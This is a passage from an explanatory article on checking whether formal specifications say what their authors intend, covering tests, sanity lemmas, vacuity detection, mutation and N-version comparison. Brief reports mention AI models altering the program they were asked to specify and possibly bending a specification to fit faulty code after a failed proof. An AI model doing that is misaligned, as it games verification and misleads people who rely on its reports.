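Small changes to a correct output can expose faults that random outputs would almost never reveal. CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, has a task that converts a number to binary and puts "db" at each end, so 0 becomes "db0db". The specification recovers each digit by subtracting the character code of "0". Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so any character with a lower code also counts as 0, and the specification accepts "db/db". A random string would hardly ever begin and end with "db", but changing the "0" in the correct answer to "/" exposes the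 fault.

When Feng and Sergey tested specifications from two benchmarks, they flagged 13 of 188 from VERINA and 18 of 104 from CLEVER, or about 10 percent in all. Their post describes all 31 as too weak. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the post, classes two of the CLEVER cases differently, one as a bug in the reference program and the other as a possibly incorrect specification. The benchmarks' authors acknowledged nearly all the faults. Ten percent is a high rate for specifications that were published as models of the right answer.

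Testing was also fast, finding the 13 faults in VERINA in nine minutes on a laptop. Having an AI prover compare VERINA's specifications with newly generated ones took about eight hours and raised the total to 16.

The third check assumes that each input has only one right output, which is often false. When a program splits a list into small and large items, as some sorting methods do, the order within each part doesn't matter, so a good specification allows several outputs and fails the check. The assumption can also lead to specifications that are too strong. Feng and colleagues built these checks into LeetProof, a system in which an AI model writes specifications and programs. Two of the 188 specifications it wrote for VERINA's tasks contained rules that nobody had asked for, such as how to break ties. The third check encourages such additions because a specification that leaves ties open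 would fail it.

### How often AI-written specifications fail

Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications for Java methods that a verifier had accepted. AI models wrote nearly all of them, and two older tools produced the rest. Of these specifications, 22.7 percent had no postcondition. In another 5.6 percent, the model had changed the program it was meant to describe.

Misu and colleagues scored postconditions on acceptance and rejection. They scored preconditions the same way, using valid inputs and inputs that make the method fail. Only 35.6 percent of the specifications scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures. More specifications reached that level on acceptance (65.2 percent) than on rejection (40.1 percent).

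Houdini, a tool that predates language models, had the best verification rate but some of the worst specifications. It starts with a large set of candidate clauses and deletes any that the verifier disproves. On one benchmark, 94 percent of its specifications passed the verifier. But the verifier never disproves a precondition, so Houdini keeps contradictory ones. In 90.7 percent of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, which made the specification vacuous.

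Many of the models in that comparison are old, but a newer one also fell short on many methods. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote a verified specification that reached 0.75 on both measures for 60 percent of the methods in one set of 120 and 25 percent in another. When Misu and colleagues let it see its scores while it worked, the figures rose to 75 and 41 percent on tests it had not seen. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved from 52 to 62 percent on the first set, although fewer of its specifications then passed the verifier. The scores are therefore useful as feedback, but they measure quality imperfectly. Two human raters agreed with the classification based on the 0.75 threshold for 67 of 100 specifications.

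In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) gave models the descriptions of 164 Python exercises, without the programs, and asked for a contract (a precondition and a postcondition) for each. They tested each contract on the correct program and on a set of buggy ones, typically about 55 per exercise. Of GPT-5's contracts that raised no false alarms on the correct program, 39.5 percent caught every buggy one. The paper defines the figure this way, but its discussion describes it as a share of all the contracts, which would make the rate among those with no false alarms about 49 percent. Either way, at least half of the contracts with no false alarms missed at least one buggy program.

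That result used inputs already known to trigger the bugs. When a verifier had to find such inputs itself, the rate fell from 39.5 to 29.9 percent.

The same experiment exposed a weakness in ordinary tests. When GPT-5 wrote only postconditions, 86.6 percent of them passed all the tests on the correct program. Only 13 percent passed when a verifier searched for counterexamples, mostly because no precondition excluded invalid inputs. For example, a postcondition for "largest prime factor" failed on the input 1, which has no prime factors. The tests contained only valid inputs, so they could not show that a precondition was missing.

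Models also copy bugs from the code they are shown. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, took 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave each program and the contest's description of the task to three models and asked for a specification, without mentioning that the program was wrong. The program should fail verification against a specification that follows the description.

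Each of the three models wrote a well-formed specification that Wang and colleagues could class as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. That figure is probably too low for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three, because the tests could not classify 42 percent of its well-formed specifications. Wang and colleagues had also turned off the models' reasoning modes.

Across the three models, 185 of the 1,730 well-formed specifications let a wrong program pass verification. In 111 of these, the model had copied the bug into the specification, while the other 74 were too weak to catch it. GPT-5.5 let the fewest wrong programs through, 33, but 27 of those cases were copied bugs. Copying was fairly uncommon, at about 6 percent of well-formed specifications, but it accounted for most of the cases in which a wrong program passed.

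One remedy is to have the model work out what the program should do before it looks at the code. This alone raised the number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. Adding several rounds of repair, guided by the verifier and an AI judge, raised it to 799. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the repairs than without them, perhaps because a model can respond to a failed proof by changing the specification to fit the faulty code.

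### Asking the user for examples

Examples can also guide a specification while it is being written. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model writes the top level of a specification first and then fills in the definitions. A solver checks each new piece against the user's examples.

In one task, a single bomb must destroy every wall in a rectangular grid by clearing one row and one column. The user's example is a grid of one cell, which contains a wall, with the bomb at position (1, 1). Suppose the model counts from 0 and defines a valid position as one whose coordinates are at least 0 and less than the size of the grid. The user counts from 1, so the example requires 1 to be less than 1, which is false. The solver can reject this definition before the model writes the one for destroying the walls, because the whole specification would be false for this example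 however that definition was written.

But users may not think of the examples that matter, so TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research, chooses examples for them. An AI model generates several candidate programs and tests from a description. The tool picks a test that some candidates pass and others fail, ideally in equal numbers, and asks the user whether it shows the right behaviour. It then drops the candidates that conflict with the answer.

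A request to "remove duplicates" could mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or keeping none. The input [1, 2, 3] gives the same output under both meanings, so the user's answer about it wouldn't show which one they intend. The input [1, 2, 2] is a better choice because keeping one copy gives [1, 2], while keeping none gives [1].

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Those who used it were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. In a separate experiment, up to five answers from simulated users raised the accuracy of the model's first program by about 46 percentage points on average. The simulated users always knew the right answer, so real users would probably gain less. TiCoder produces programs and approved tests, not a general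 specification, but the tests could serve as the known pairs for checking one.

### Testing against real systems

Some specifications can be tested against data from a working system. *SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) presents a formal model of how file systems should behave under POSIX, the standard that Unix-like operating systems broadly follow. The team ran more than 21,000 tests on about 40 configurations of real file systems, recorded the results, and checked whether the model allowed each one.

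The model has to allow a range of behaviour, because POSIX leaves many details open and Linux, macOS and FreeBSD differ. If the model forbids something a real file system did, either the model is too strong or the file system has a bug, and a person has to decide which. The researchers found differences between systems and serious flaws in some of them. But recordings of real behaviour, like replayed scenarios in animation, are a poor way to find out that a model is too weak.

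Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, avoids this problem by using a model that computes a definite answer. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the developers wrote a model they could prove properties about, and separately wrote the fast program that customers use. They then generated large numbers of random rules and requests, ran both versions, and investigated every disagreement. This and other property-based testing found 21 bugs, and the proofs found four. Agreement between the two versions does not show that either does what users want.

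Testing is also worthwhile after a proof has succeeded. Fonseca and colleagues tested three verified systems and read their code, and found 16 bugs, three of them in the specifications. They then built a testing toolkit for the places where proved code meets unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### Who supplies the right answers

All these methods need a way to determine the right output. The easiest is to run an existing program, but its answers will reflect its bugs. An answer worked out from the original request would expose those bugs.

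An AI model can also write the tests. In LeetProof, the model that drafts a specification also drafts about ten tests for it. These tests catch slips in the logic, but not a misreading that the tests and the specification share. Feng and Sergey recommend that a person check the input-output pairs. This is realistic for sorting three numbers, but much less so when people need the program because the right output is hard to work out by hand.

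Even perfect answers cover only the inputs tested. Misu and colleagues chose five tests per Java method, mainly for how much of the program they ran, and these reached about 98 percent of the program's branches. Yet roughly one in ten small changes to the programs did not affect the result of any of the five tests. Some of those changes were harmless, but the rest show that a test can run faulty code without revealing the fault.

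Errors that affect only rare inputs are even harder to catch. After all its checks, LeetProof still had three incorrect specifications. Each wrongly restricted certain edge cases, and none of the tests covered those cases.

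## Proving small consequences that ought to hold

Another way to check a specification is to try to prove a sanity lemma, a statement that must follow from the specification if it means what its authors intended.

Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, a report written mainly for the officials who certify aircraft, recommends "challenging" a specification in this way. Rushby's term for the lemma is a "putative theorem", meaning one that people suppose to be true. The example is sorting. Sorting a list that is already sorted should not change it:

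sort(sort(*x*)) = sort(*x*)

If the specification requires only that the output be in order, nobody can prove that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. That requirement allows a program that returns [2] when given [1], and [1] when given anything else. Given [3, 1, 3], the program returns [1], and running it again on that result returns [2]. The failed proof would lead an author to the missing clause, which requires the output to keep the same items as the input. Rushby notes that early specifications of sorting did omit this clause.

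With both clauses in place, the lemma is provable for plain numbers. It still fails for records sorted by date, because a program could swap two records with the same date every time it runs. The authors then have to decide whether the order of tied records matters, and may leave it unspecified.

A successful proof tells them less. A specification that demands the empty list for every input also satisfies the lemma.

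### Booking a seat

PVS is a specification language with a built-in prover, developed at SRI International, where Rushby worked. Rushby and Stringer-Calvert (1996), in *A Less Elementary Tutorial for the PVS Specification and Verification System*, apply it to an airline booking system first specified by Ricky Butler of NASA. The system can book a seat, cancel a booking and look up a passenger's seat. The tutorial proves several lemmas about these operations, including four that come to this in English:

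- If a passenger has no seat on a flight, booking one and then cancelling it leaves the database as it was.
- After a cancellation, the passenger has no seat on that flight.
- If a seat of the preferred type is free, the passenger has a seat after booking.
- If the passenger also had no seat before, looking up the new one gives a seat of the preferred type.

The condition in the first lemma is necessary because, when a passenger already has a seat, a second booking changes nothing and the cancellation then removes the original seat.

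All four lemmas would hold for a system that put every passenger who wanted a window into seat 1A. The further property that no two passengers share a seat rules this out, and Rushby and Stringer-Calvert prove that booking and cancelling both preserve it.

The specification describes how the system picks the next seat only through axioms, which are statements that the prover accepts without proof. The axioms require that, as long as some seat of the preferred type is unassigned, the next seat exists, is free and is of that type. Suppose an engineer later defines a window seat as any seat in position 1, and one aircraft has no such seat in its exit row. When every real seat is taken, the missing seat still counts as unassigned, so the axioms require a free window seat to exist when none does.

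The axioms now contradict the definition. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could prove all four lemmas and also prove that they are false. Proving lemmas is therefore pointless until somebody has shown that the specification is consistent. Rushby admits that he once published a specification that turned out to be inconsistent.

### Six standard lemmas

Most sanity lemmas belong to a few standard kinds. The whole-number square root, one of Fuchs's examples, is small enough to show them all. Here Pre(*x*) is *x* ≥ 0 and Post(*x*, *r*) is *r*² ≤ *x* < (*r* + 1)², where *r* is a non-negative whole number.

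| What the lemma states | Formula | In the example | A slip it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something satisfies the specification | ∃*x* ∃*r*: Pre(*x*) ∧ Post(*x*, *r*) | *x* = 10, *r* = 3 | Bounds swapped: (*r* + 1)² ≤ *x* < *r*² |
| The precondition can occur | ∃*x*: Pre(*x*) | *x* = 0 | "*x* ≥ 0 and *x* < 0" |
| The output is unique, where only one is right | Pre(*x*) ∧ Post(*x*, *r*) ∧ Post(*x*, *s*) ⇒ *r* = *s* | 10 has only the root 3 | No upper bound, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 all count |
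| A known case comes out right | Post(9, 3) | 9 ≤ 9 < 16 | *r*² < *x* instead of *r*² ≤ *x* |
| A known wrong case is excluded | ¬Post(10, 2) | 10 is not less than 9 | (*r* + 2)² instead of (*r* + 1)² |
| The definition agrees with an older one | Pre(*x*) ⇒ (Post(*x*, *r*) ⇔ *r* = ⌊√*x*⌋) | *r* is √*x* rounded down | Any of these slips in the postcondition |

The first lemma implies the second, but when the first fails, checking the second shows whether the precondition is the cause. The second lemma would have exposed the contradictory preconditions that the older tool Houdini kept in most of its verified specifications. A stronger form of the first lemma requires that *every* permitted input have an acceptable output. A sorting specification that requires each item to be strictly smaller than the next satisfies the weaker form, since [2, 1] can become [1, 2], but not the stronger one, since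 [3, 1, 3] has no valid output.

Known cases are the tests of the previous section, stated as theorems. They are most useful at boundary values. Post(10, 3) holds whether the author wrote < or ≤ for the lower bound, but Post(9, 3) holds only with ≤.

Agreement with an older definition is the strongest lemma in the table, provided the older definition is right. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a 2026 university course, gives an example from a project that builds the elementary functions out of exponentials and logarithms. The obvious candidate for √*x* is exp(½ log *x*), which agrees with √*x* for every positive *x* but not at zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's library assigns it the value 0, so the candidate gives exp(0) = 1 instead of 0. Anyone who tries to prove that the two agree for all *x* ≥ 0 gets stuck at *x*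 = 0.

### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

The lecture also gives a theorem that Lean accepts: if *p* is prime and *p* = 4, then *p* is odd. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuous. The contradiction is easy to see here, but in a hardware design it may take thousands of lines to establish that some condition never arises.

Engineers who use model checkers often write properties about sequences of events, such as "every request is eventually acknowledged":

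always (request ⇒ eventually acknowledged)

*How Vacuous is Vacuous?* points out that the property "every request is followed by an acknowledgment" may hold because the system never generates a request. The model checker then reports success, usually without further information, whereas a failure would come with a counterexample.

Beer and colleagues at IBM devised a mechanical check for this in the 1990s. They call a property vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula would not change whether the property holds. Trying every formula is impossible, but if the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the formula that makes the property hardest to satisfy. For "eventually acknowledged", that formula is "false", and the property becomes "always (request ⇒ false)", which means that no request ever occurs. If the model checker confirms this, the original property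 held vacuously.

For "request", which is a condition, the hardest replacement is "true". The property then requires that at every moment an acknowledgement is still to come, whether or not anyone asked. Three small systems show how the two replacements differ:

| System | Original property | "Eventually acknowledged" replaced by false | "Request" replaced by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no requests and no acknowledgements | holds | holds, so vacuous | fails |
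| Acknowledges each request, and may stop receiving them | holds | fails | fails |
| Receives requests, but its acknowledge signal is stuck on | holds | fails | holds, so vacuous |

When the altered property fails, the model checker's counterexample is also useful. For the second system, replacing "eventually acknowledged" with false makes the model checker return a run that contains a request. Since the original property holds, this run must also contain an acknowledgement, and a person can judge whether it shows the intended behaviour. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, by Kupferman and Vardi, calls such runs "interesting witnesses" and extends the method to more expressive kinds of formula.

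Beer and colleagues reported that typically about 20 percent of properties held vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, vacuity always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the model of the environment. Their report summarizes experience at IBM rather than a controlled measurement, and later reports are less emphatic. *Vacuity in practice*, which Ben-David, a co-author of the IBM work, wrote with Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous result as a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also take a lot of computation to check, so users may wait a long time for results they don't care about.

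The table shows how both reports can be right. If a system never receives a request, the model almost certainly contains an error, but an acknowledge signal that stays on may be a fault in one design and deliberate in another.

The same replacements can be useful before there is any system to check. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* applies them to the specification itself and finds that detecting this kind of vacuity is computationally no harder than other simple checks on properties.

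A property can also pass every vacuity check and still be too weak. "Every request is eventually acknowledged" allows a single acknowledgement to answer ten requests and to arrive a year later.

### Changing the system

Vacuity detection alters the property and keeps the system fixed, while mutation coverage makes a small change to the system and checks whether any property fails. If none does, either the change was harmless or the properties leave that part of the system unconstrained. Coverage is the share of changed systems, or mutants, that violate at least one property.

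The repaired airlock model from the section on animation shows how this finds missing requirements. The engineer has written two properties: at least one door is always closed, and the outer door is open only at pressure 0. Here are three mutants, with a third property that the engineer has not yet thought of:

| Change to the model | One door is always closed | Outer door open only at 0 | Inner door open only at 100 |
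|---|---|---|---|
| The outer door may open at any pressure | holds | **fails** | holds |
| The pump may run while the inner door is open | holds | holds | **fails** |
| The inner door may open without a check on the outer door | holds | holds | holds |

The second mutant pumps the air out of the chamber while the door to the space station is open. Neither of the engineer's two properties forbids that. The engineer sees the mutant survive, realises that the inner door needs its own rule, and adds the third property.

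The third mutant survives all three properties, but it is harmless. The outer door is open only at pressure 0, and the inner door opens only at pressure 100, so the two can never be open together even without the extra check. A computer can generate thousands of mutants like these, but someone has to work out whether each survivor reveals a missing property or a redundant check.

### False statements and weak statements

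Mathematicians who formalise theorems face the same faults, and one kind is much easier to notice than the other. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Zero is a natural number in Lean, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 with *n* = 3 gives 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement has to require that both *a* and *b* are positive, because requiring only that the three numbers are not all zero would still allow 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

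Trying to prove the theorem is enough to catch this mistake, without a sanity lemma. A false statement has no proof, so the attempt eventually fails, perhaps on the case that refutes the statement.

Suppose the author writes "for some *n* ≥ 3" instead of "for every *n* ≥ 3", and gets the rest right. The resulting statement follows from the case *n* = 4, which Fermat himself proved. Lean would accept the proof whatever name the author gave the theorem. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's list of guidelines for people who think they have proved something, warns that it is very easy to give the name of the Riemann hypothesis to a complicated statement that says something else.

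Trying to prove a statement exposes the mistake if the statement is false, because the proof cannot succeed, but not if the statement is merely too weak. A successful proof is therefore some evidence that the statement is right. Xena makes this argument about the classification of finite simple groups, where the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof went through. A definition that wrongly left out a group would probably have made the theorem false. But the proof is no evidence against errors that made the theorem easier to prove.

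The asymmetry is also weaker for open problems, because a failed proof attempt might mean that the formal statement is wrong or just that the problem is hard. Trying to prove the negation helps, because a misstated conjecture often has a trivial counterexample, as the misstated version of Fermat's theorem did above.

A faulty definition can make a theorem false or weak, depending on where it occurs. If "good clock" is defined too narrowly, a theorem that good clocks stay synchronised covers fewer clocks and becomes easier to prove. Rushby and Friedrich von Henke made this mistake when they verified an algorithm for synchronising the clocks of several processors. One axiom had < where ≤ would have been better, so perfect clocks did not count as good. Another researcher, Young, found the error by noticing this, although the axioms were still consistent. Rushby recommends proving that perfect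 clocks satisfy such a definition and that stopped clocks do not.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment used lemmas of this kind on much more difficult definitions. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to write a machine-checked proof of a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, whose original proof he had found hard to be sure of. A group led by Johan Commelin finished the proof in Lean in July 2022. The final statement takes a few lines, but it depends on many layers of definitions, some of them new to Lean. The group therefore added a folder of examples proving familiar facts about the defined objects, so that mathematicians could convince themselves that the definitions were right without reading all of them.

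Some facts test a definition better than others. If a definition is meant to describe the real numbers, proving that 1 + 1 = 2 is weak evidence, because this also holds for the whole numbers and the fractions. It is far more informative to prove that the defined numbers form a complete ordered field. All complete ordered fields are isomorphic, so the definition must describe the real numbers, whatever notation it uses. Few definitions in engineering have a lemma that identifies them so completely.

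### Arm's processor specification

Arm designs processor architectures, and its specification defines what every chip built to them must do. *Defining interfaces between hardware and software* (Reid, 2019), a thesis that collects papers from 2016 and 2017, describes how Arm made this specification precise enough for a computer to run. The initial cleanup changed about 12 percent of the lines of code to fix syntax and type errors, few of which would have confused a human reader.

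Arm then ran its test suites on the specification. The suites for v8-M, the version for small embedded processors, amounted to 3,500 programs and more than 250 million instructions. After the testing, Reid tried to prove general properties of the v8-M specification and found twelve bugs, two of which affected security (*Who guards the guards?*, 2017).

The specification has more than 15,000 lines. Reid wrote 59 properties, many of them based on rules in the English part of Arm's manual. One rule concerns "lockup", in which a processor stops executing instructions because it has hit a fault that it cannot report. In slightly simplified form, the property is:

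the processor leaves lockup ⇒ a cold reset ∨ a warm reset ∨ it enters debug mode ∨ it takes an exception

An exception is an interruption that makes the processor switch to other code. A program translated each property, together with the specification, into a formula for the solver Z3, which either proved the property or looked for a counterexample.

Reid first tested the method on a bug that Arm's architects had already found. They told him only the symptom, which was that the processor sometimes failed to record which stack it had been using when an exception interrupted it. Reid wrote a property requiring the record to be correct. The solver returned a counterexample in which an exception went wrong while the processor was already handling one of the highest priority. The architects confirmed that this was a possible symptom of their bug. After they fixed the bug, the solver proved the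 property.

Some of the other bugs were simple slips, such as an uninitialised variable. The most serious was in the version of the architecture without security extensions, where every memory access should count as non-secure. The solver found a case in which the processor treated accesses as secure. Reid says this version had received relatively little testing, so the bug is weak evidence that proofs find what thorough testing misses. None of the bugs had affected actual processors, because Arm's chip designers also had extensive test suites and the English rules to work from.

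The properties were often wrong too. One required that an exception can interrupt the processor only if its priority is higher than that of the current task. The solver found a legitimate counterexample, in which the processor hits a fault while returning from an earlier interruption, and Reid amended the property. In another case, the English rule described the previous version of the architecture. In total, the work revealed nine problems in the English text.

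Across two versions of the architecture, there were 315 checks, including those for the assertions and array bounds in the specification. The solver proved 299, rejected three and ran out of time on 13. Seven of the unfinished checks concerned invariants that the other proofs assume, so even the successful proofs were provisional, though still good enough for finding bugs.

### Who chooses the lemmas

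Sanity lemmas are also formal text, so they can be vacuous or misstated. The people who write them usually wrote the specification too, and if they never thought about ties in a sorted list, they won't write a lemma about ties.

The first part of this objection is easier to answer, because a lemma can be much shorter than the specification it checks. A passenger could judge "no two people share a seat" without knowing any logic. An author can also run the standard checks on a lemma, such as checking whether its condition ever arises.

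Errors that the specification and the property share are harder to deal with. Reid worried about this "common-mode failure". Many of the English rules in Arm's manual repeated the formal text almost line by line, so Reid set them aside and preferred rules about the behaviour of the processor as a whole, which is how the architects talk about it. But when a rule was ambiguous, Reid tended to formalise several readings, see which of them the specification satisfied, and then ask the architects whether that was the one they meant. Without the last step, this method would copy the specification's errors into the properties.

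Authors can also take their lemmas from someone else's list. Rushby describes one by Jaffe and Leveson for systems that control physical processes. If a specification defines what to do when the height is below 50, it must also define what to do at 50 or above, and what to do when no height reading arrives. Every input needs a time limit, and every command needs a response for when nothing happens. According to a study by Lutz that Rushby cites, a checklist based on these criteria would have identified over 75 percent of the safety-critical faults that engineers discovered during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz made this judgement in hindsight, but the spacecraft's engineers had evidently not asked all of these questions.

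Vacuity detection and mutation generate checks automatically, so they can draw attention to a part of the specification that nobody had considered. However, they use no information about what the users want.

A lemma can also inherit an error from definitions it shares with the specification. In the booking system, one lemma states that a passenger who asks for a window seat gets one. If an engineer swaps window and aisle when defining the seat types, the lemma is still provable because it relies on the same definition. To catch the mistake, somebody has to write down a fact about a real aircraft, such as that seat 1A is next to a window.

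## Comparing a specification with a second version

Another way to catch a mistake like swapping window and aisle seats is to have a second engineer write the whole specification without looking at the first version, and then compare the two. If only one engineer makes the swap, the specifications will differ on seat 1A.

When both versions are formal, a solver can search for an input-output pair that one version accepts and the other rejects. If it finds such a pair, at least one version doesn't match the intent, and a person can decide whether the pair should be accepted. If it proves that no such pair exists, the versions are equivalent, so any mistake in one is also in the other. Equivalence is stronger evidence that both are correct when separate authors rarely make the same mistake.

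### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system takes the majority output. The method is very reliable if the programs fail independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then both fail on only one in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with a trusted program's. Six versions never failed. But two or more versions failed together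 on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The geometry was hard, and people made mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson did not blame the requirements, which they had already revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities.

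Critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had used a process close to the one the critics favoured and had also found that failures were not independent. They had concluded only that reliability estimates that assume independent failures may be too optimistic, not that multiple versions are useless.

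Engineers had already tried the same idea on specifications. In one project that Knight and Leveson mention, Ramamoorthy and colleagues compared two independently written formal specifications mathematically and repaired the faults they found before anyone wrote the software. In another project, one person wrote specifications in three different languages. Knight and Leveson call their independence "syntactic only", since a single author's misunderstanding could end up in all three.

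### AI models as authors

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI systems in place of students. They obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes *through* the three points, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Systems from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

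Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two better programs would outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two members failed on each of them.

Using different models helps only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs from different models achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24 percent when one model wrote all five. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, where specifications also tend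 to be wrong.

### When agreement misleads

Dai and colleagues found the same pattern in specifications. They asked one model, Qwen3.6-Flash, for 30 specifications of the exercise about finding the last drop in a list. Five were right, but eight made the same mistake of allowing the answer −1 even when the list contains a drop, so a vote would choose the wrong specification.

Suppose a checker draws two specifications independently, with the same chances as in this sample, and accepts them if they are equivalent:

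- The chance that both are right is 5/30 × 5/30 = 25/900.
- The chance that both contain the common error is 8/30 × 8/30 = 64/900.

If we count only these two kinds of agreement, the accepted specification is right in 25 of 89 cases (25 right and 64 wrong), or about 28 percent. This is an upper limit because none of the other 17 samples was right either, so any agreement among them would add to the wrong cases.

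This is better than accepting a single draw, which is right 17 percent of the time. But requiring more draws to agree lowers the accuracy, because repetition favours the most common answer, which is wrong here. If three draws agree, they are right at most 125/(125 + 512) of the time, or about 20 percent. If ten agree, they are right less than 1 percent of the time.

In general, if *r* is the chance of a right specification and *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the chances of each distinct error, two agreeing draws are right with probability

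*r*² / (*r*² + *e*₁² + *e*₂² + …)

The total error rate therefore matters less than how the errors are spread. If the 25 incorrect samples had each contained a different error, the same calculation would give 25/(25 + 25), or 50 percent, even though the model had not improved.

### Two languages for one request

Dai and colleagues try to spread the errors by making the model express the same request in two languages with different structures. They call the languages "contrapuntal", after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. The method has four steps:

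1. The model writes ten ordinary specifications, called seeds, in a standard logical notation.
2. A program cuts the seeds into fragments and turns the fragments into the vocabulary of two new languages. Both languages must be able to express every seed, but no seed may have the same structure in both.
3. The model writes ten specifications in each language, working from the original request.
4. The program expands these back into ordinary logic and keeps a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

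Two languages can build the same rule from different pieces. For the rule "if the list is empty, the result is −1", one language might use two pieces, "if the list is empty, then …" and "the result is −1". The other might need three, "if … then …", "the list is empty" and "the result is −1". The rule means the same in both, but the model has to assemble it differently each time, so it is less likely to make the same mistake twice. Even a wrong seed can contribute useful fragments. In the exercise about drops, both languages included a piece that keeps a specification from always allowing −1, and the specifications that matched across them were right.

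The researchers tested the method on two collections of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as right if it admitted every known correct output and rejected at least one output of every buggy program. The table gives the percentage of accepted specifications that were right, next to the figure for the best rival method in each case:

| Tasks | Model | Best rival | Two languages |
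|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-5.4 mini | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, no reasoning | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 26.4 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, no reasoning | 43.7 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning | 57.9 | 63.9 |

The average relative gain is 12.0 percent on HumanEval+ and 42.9 percent on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench average is high in large part because GPT-5.4 mini's rate nearly doubled. With Qwen's reasoning switched on, the method raised the rate by six percentage points on LiveCodeBench and lowered it by two on HumanEval+. In every row, at least 31 percent of the accepted specifications still fell short, some only because the solver ran out of time on a test.

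Accepted specifications that admitted all the correct outputs rejected 98.6 percent of buggy programs on HumanEval+ and 96.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 92.8 and 78.3 percent for the strongest alternative.

The results depend on how the two languages are built. When Dai and colleagues split the seeds at random into two halves and built one language from each, without the other requirements, the share of accepted specifications that were right fell by 15 percent in relative terms. They also measured how often two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way. On HumanEval+, this happened for 25.2 percent of such pairs written in one language and 21.9 percent of those written across two. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 10.1 and 5.7 percent. Using two languages made the errors more varied, but only slightly on HumanEval+. The two languages still share an author and a set of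 seeds, much as the three specifications from the 1980s shared an author.

The method accepted no specification for 70 percent of HumanEval+ tasks and 91 percent of LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted a specification for 73 percent of the HumanEval+ tasks, but the seeds included a correct one for only 39 percent, so voting must often have accepted a wrong one. For verification, accepting nothing is usually better than accepting a wrong specification, because someone then knows that the task still needs attention. But this outcome is sometimes avoidable, because in about a sixth of the method's failures, the solver could not determine whether two specifications were equivalent.

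Disagreement between the languages can also show that the request is unclear. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but doesn't cover the case where the word being searched for is empty. Of 22 usable specifications that the model wrote directly, 13 formed one group that required the answer "true" in that case, and only two required "false". In one of the new languages, eight of ten specifications required "false", while in the other all ten required "true". Someone who saw only the original vote could dismiss "false" as a rare error, but the disagreement between the languages gives a reason to ask the user which answer is intended.

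### Translating a specification back

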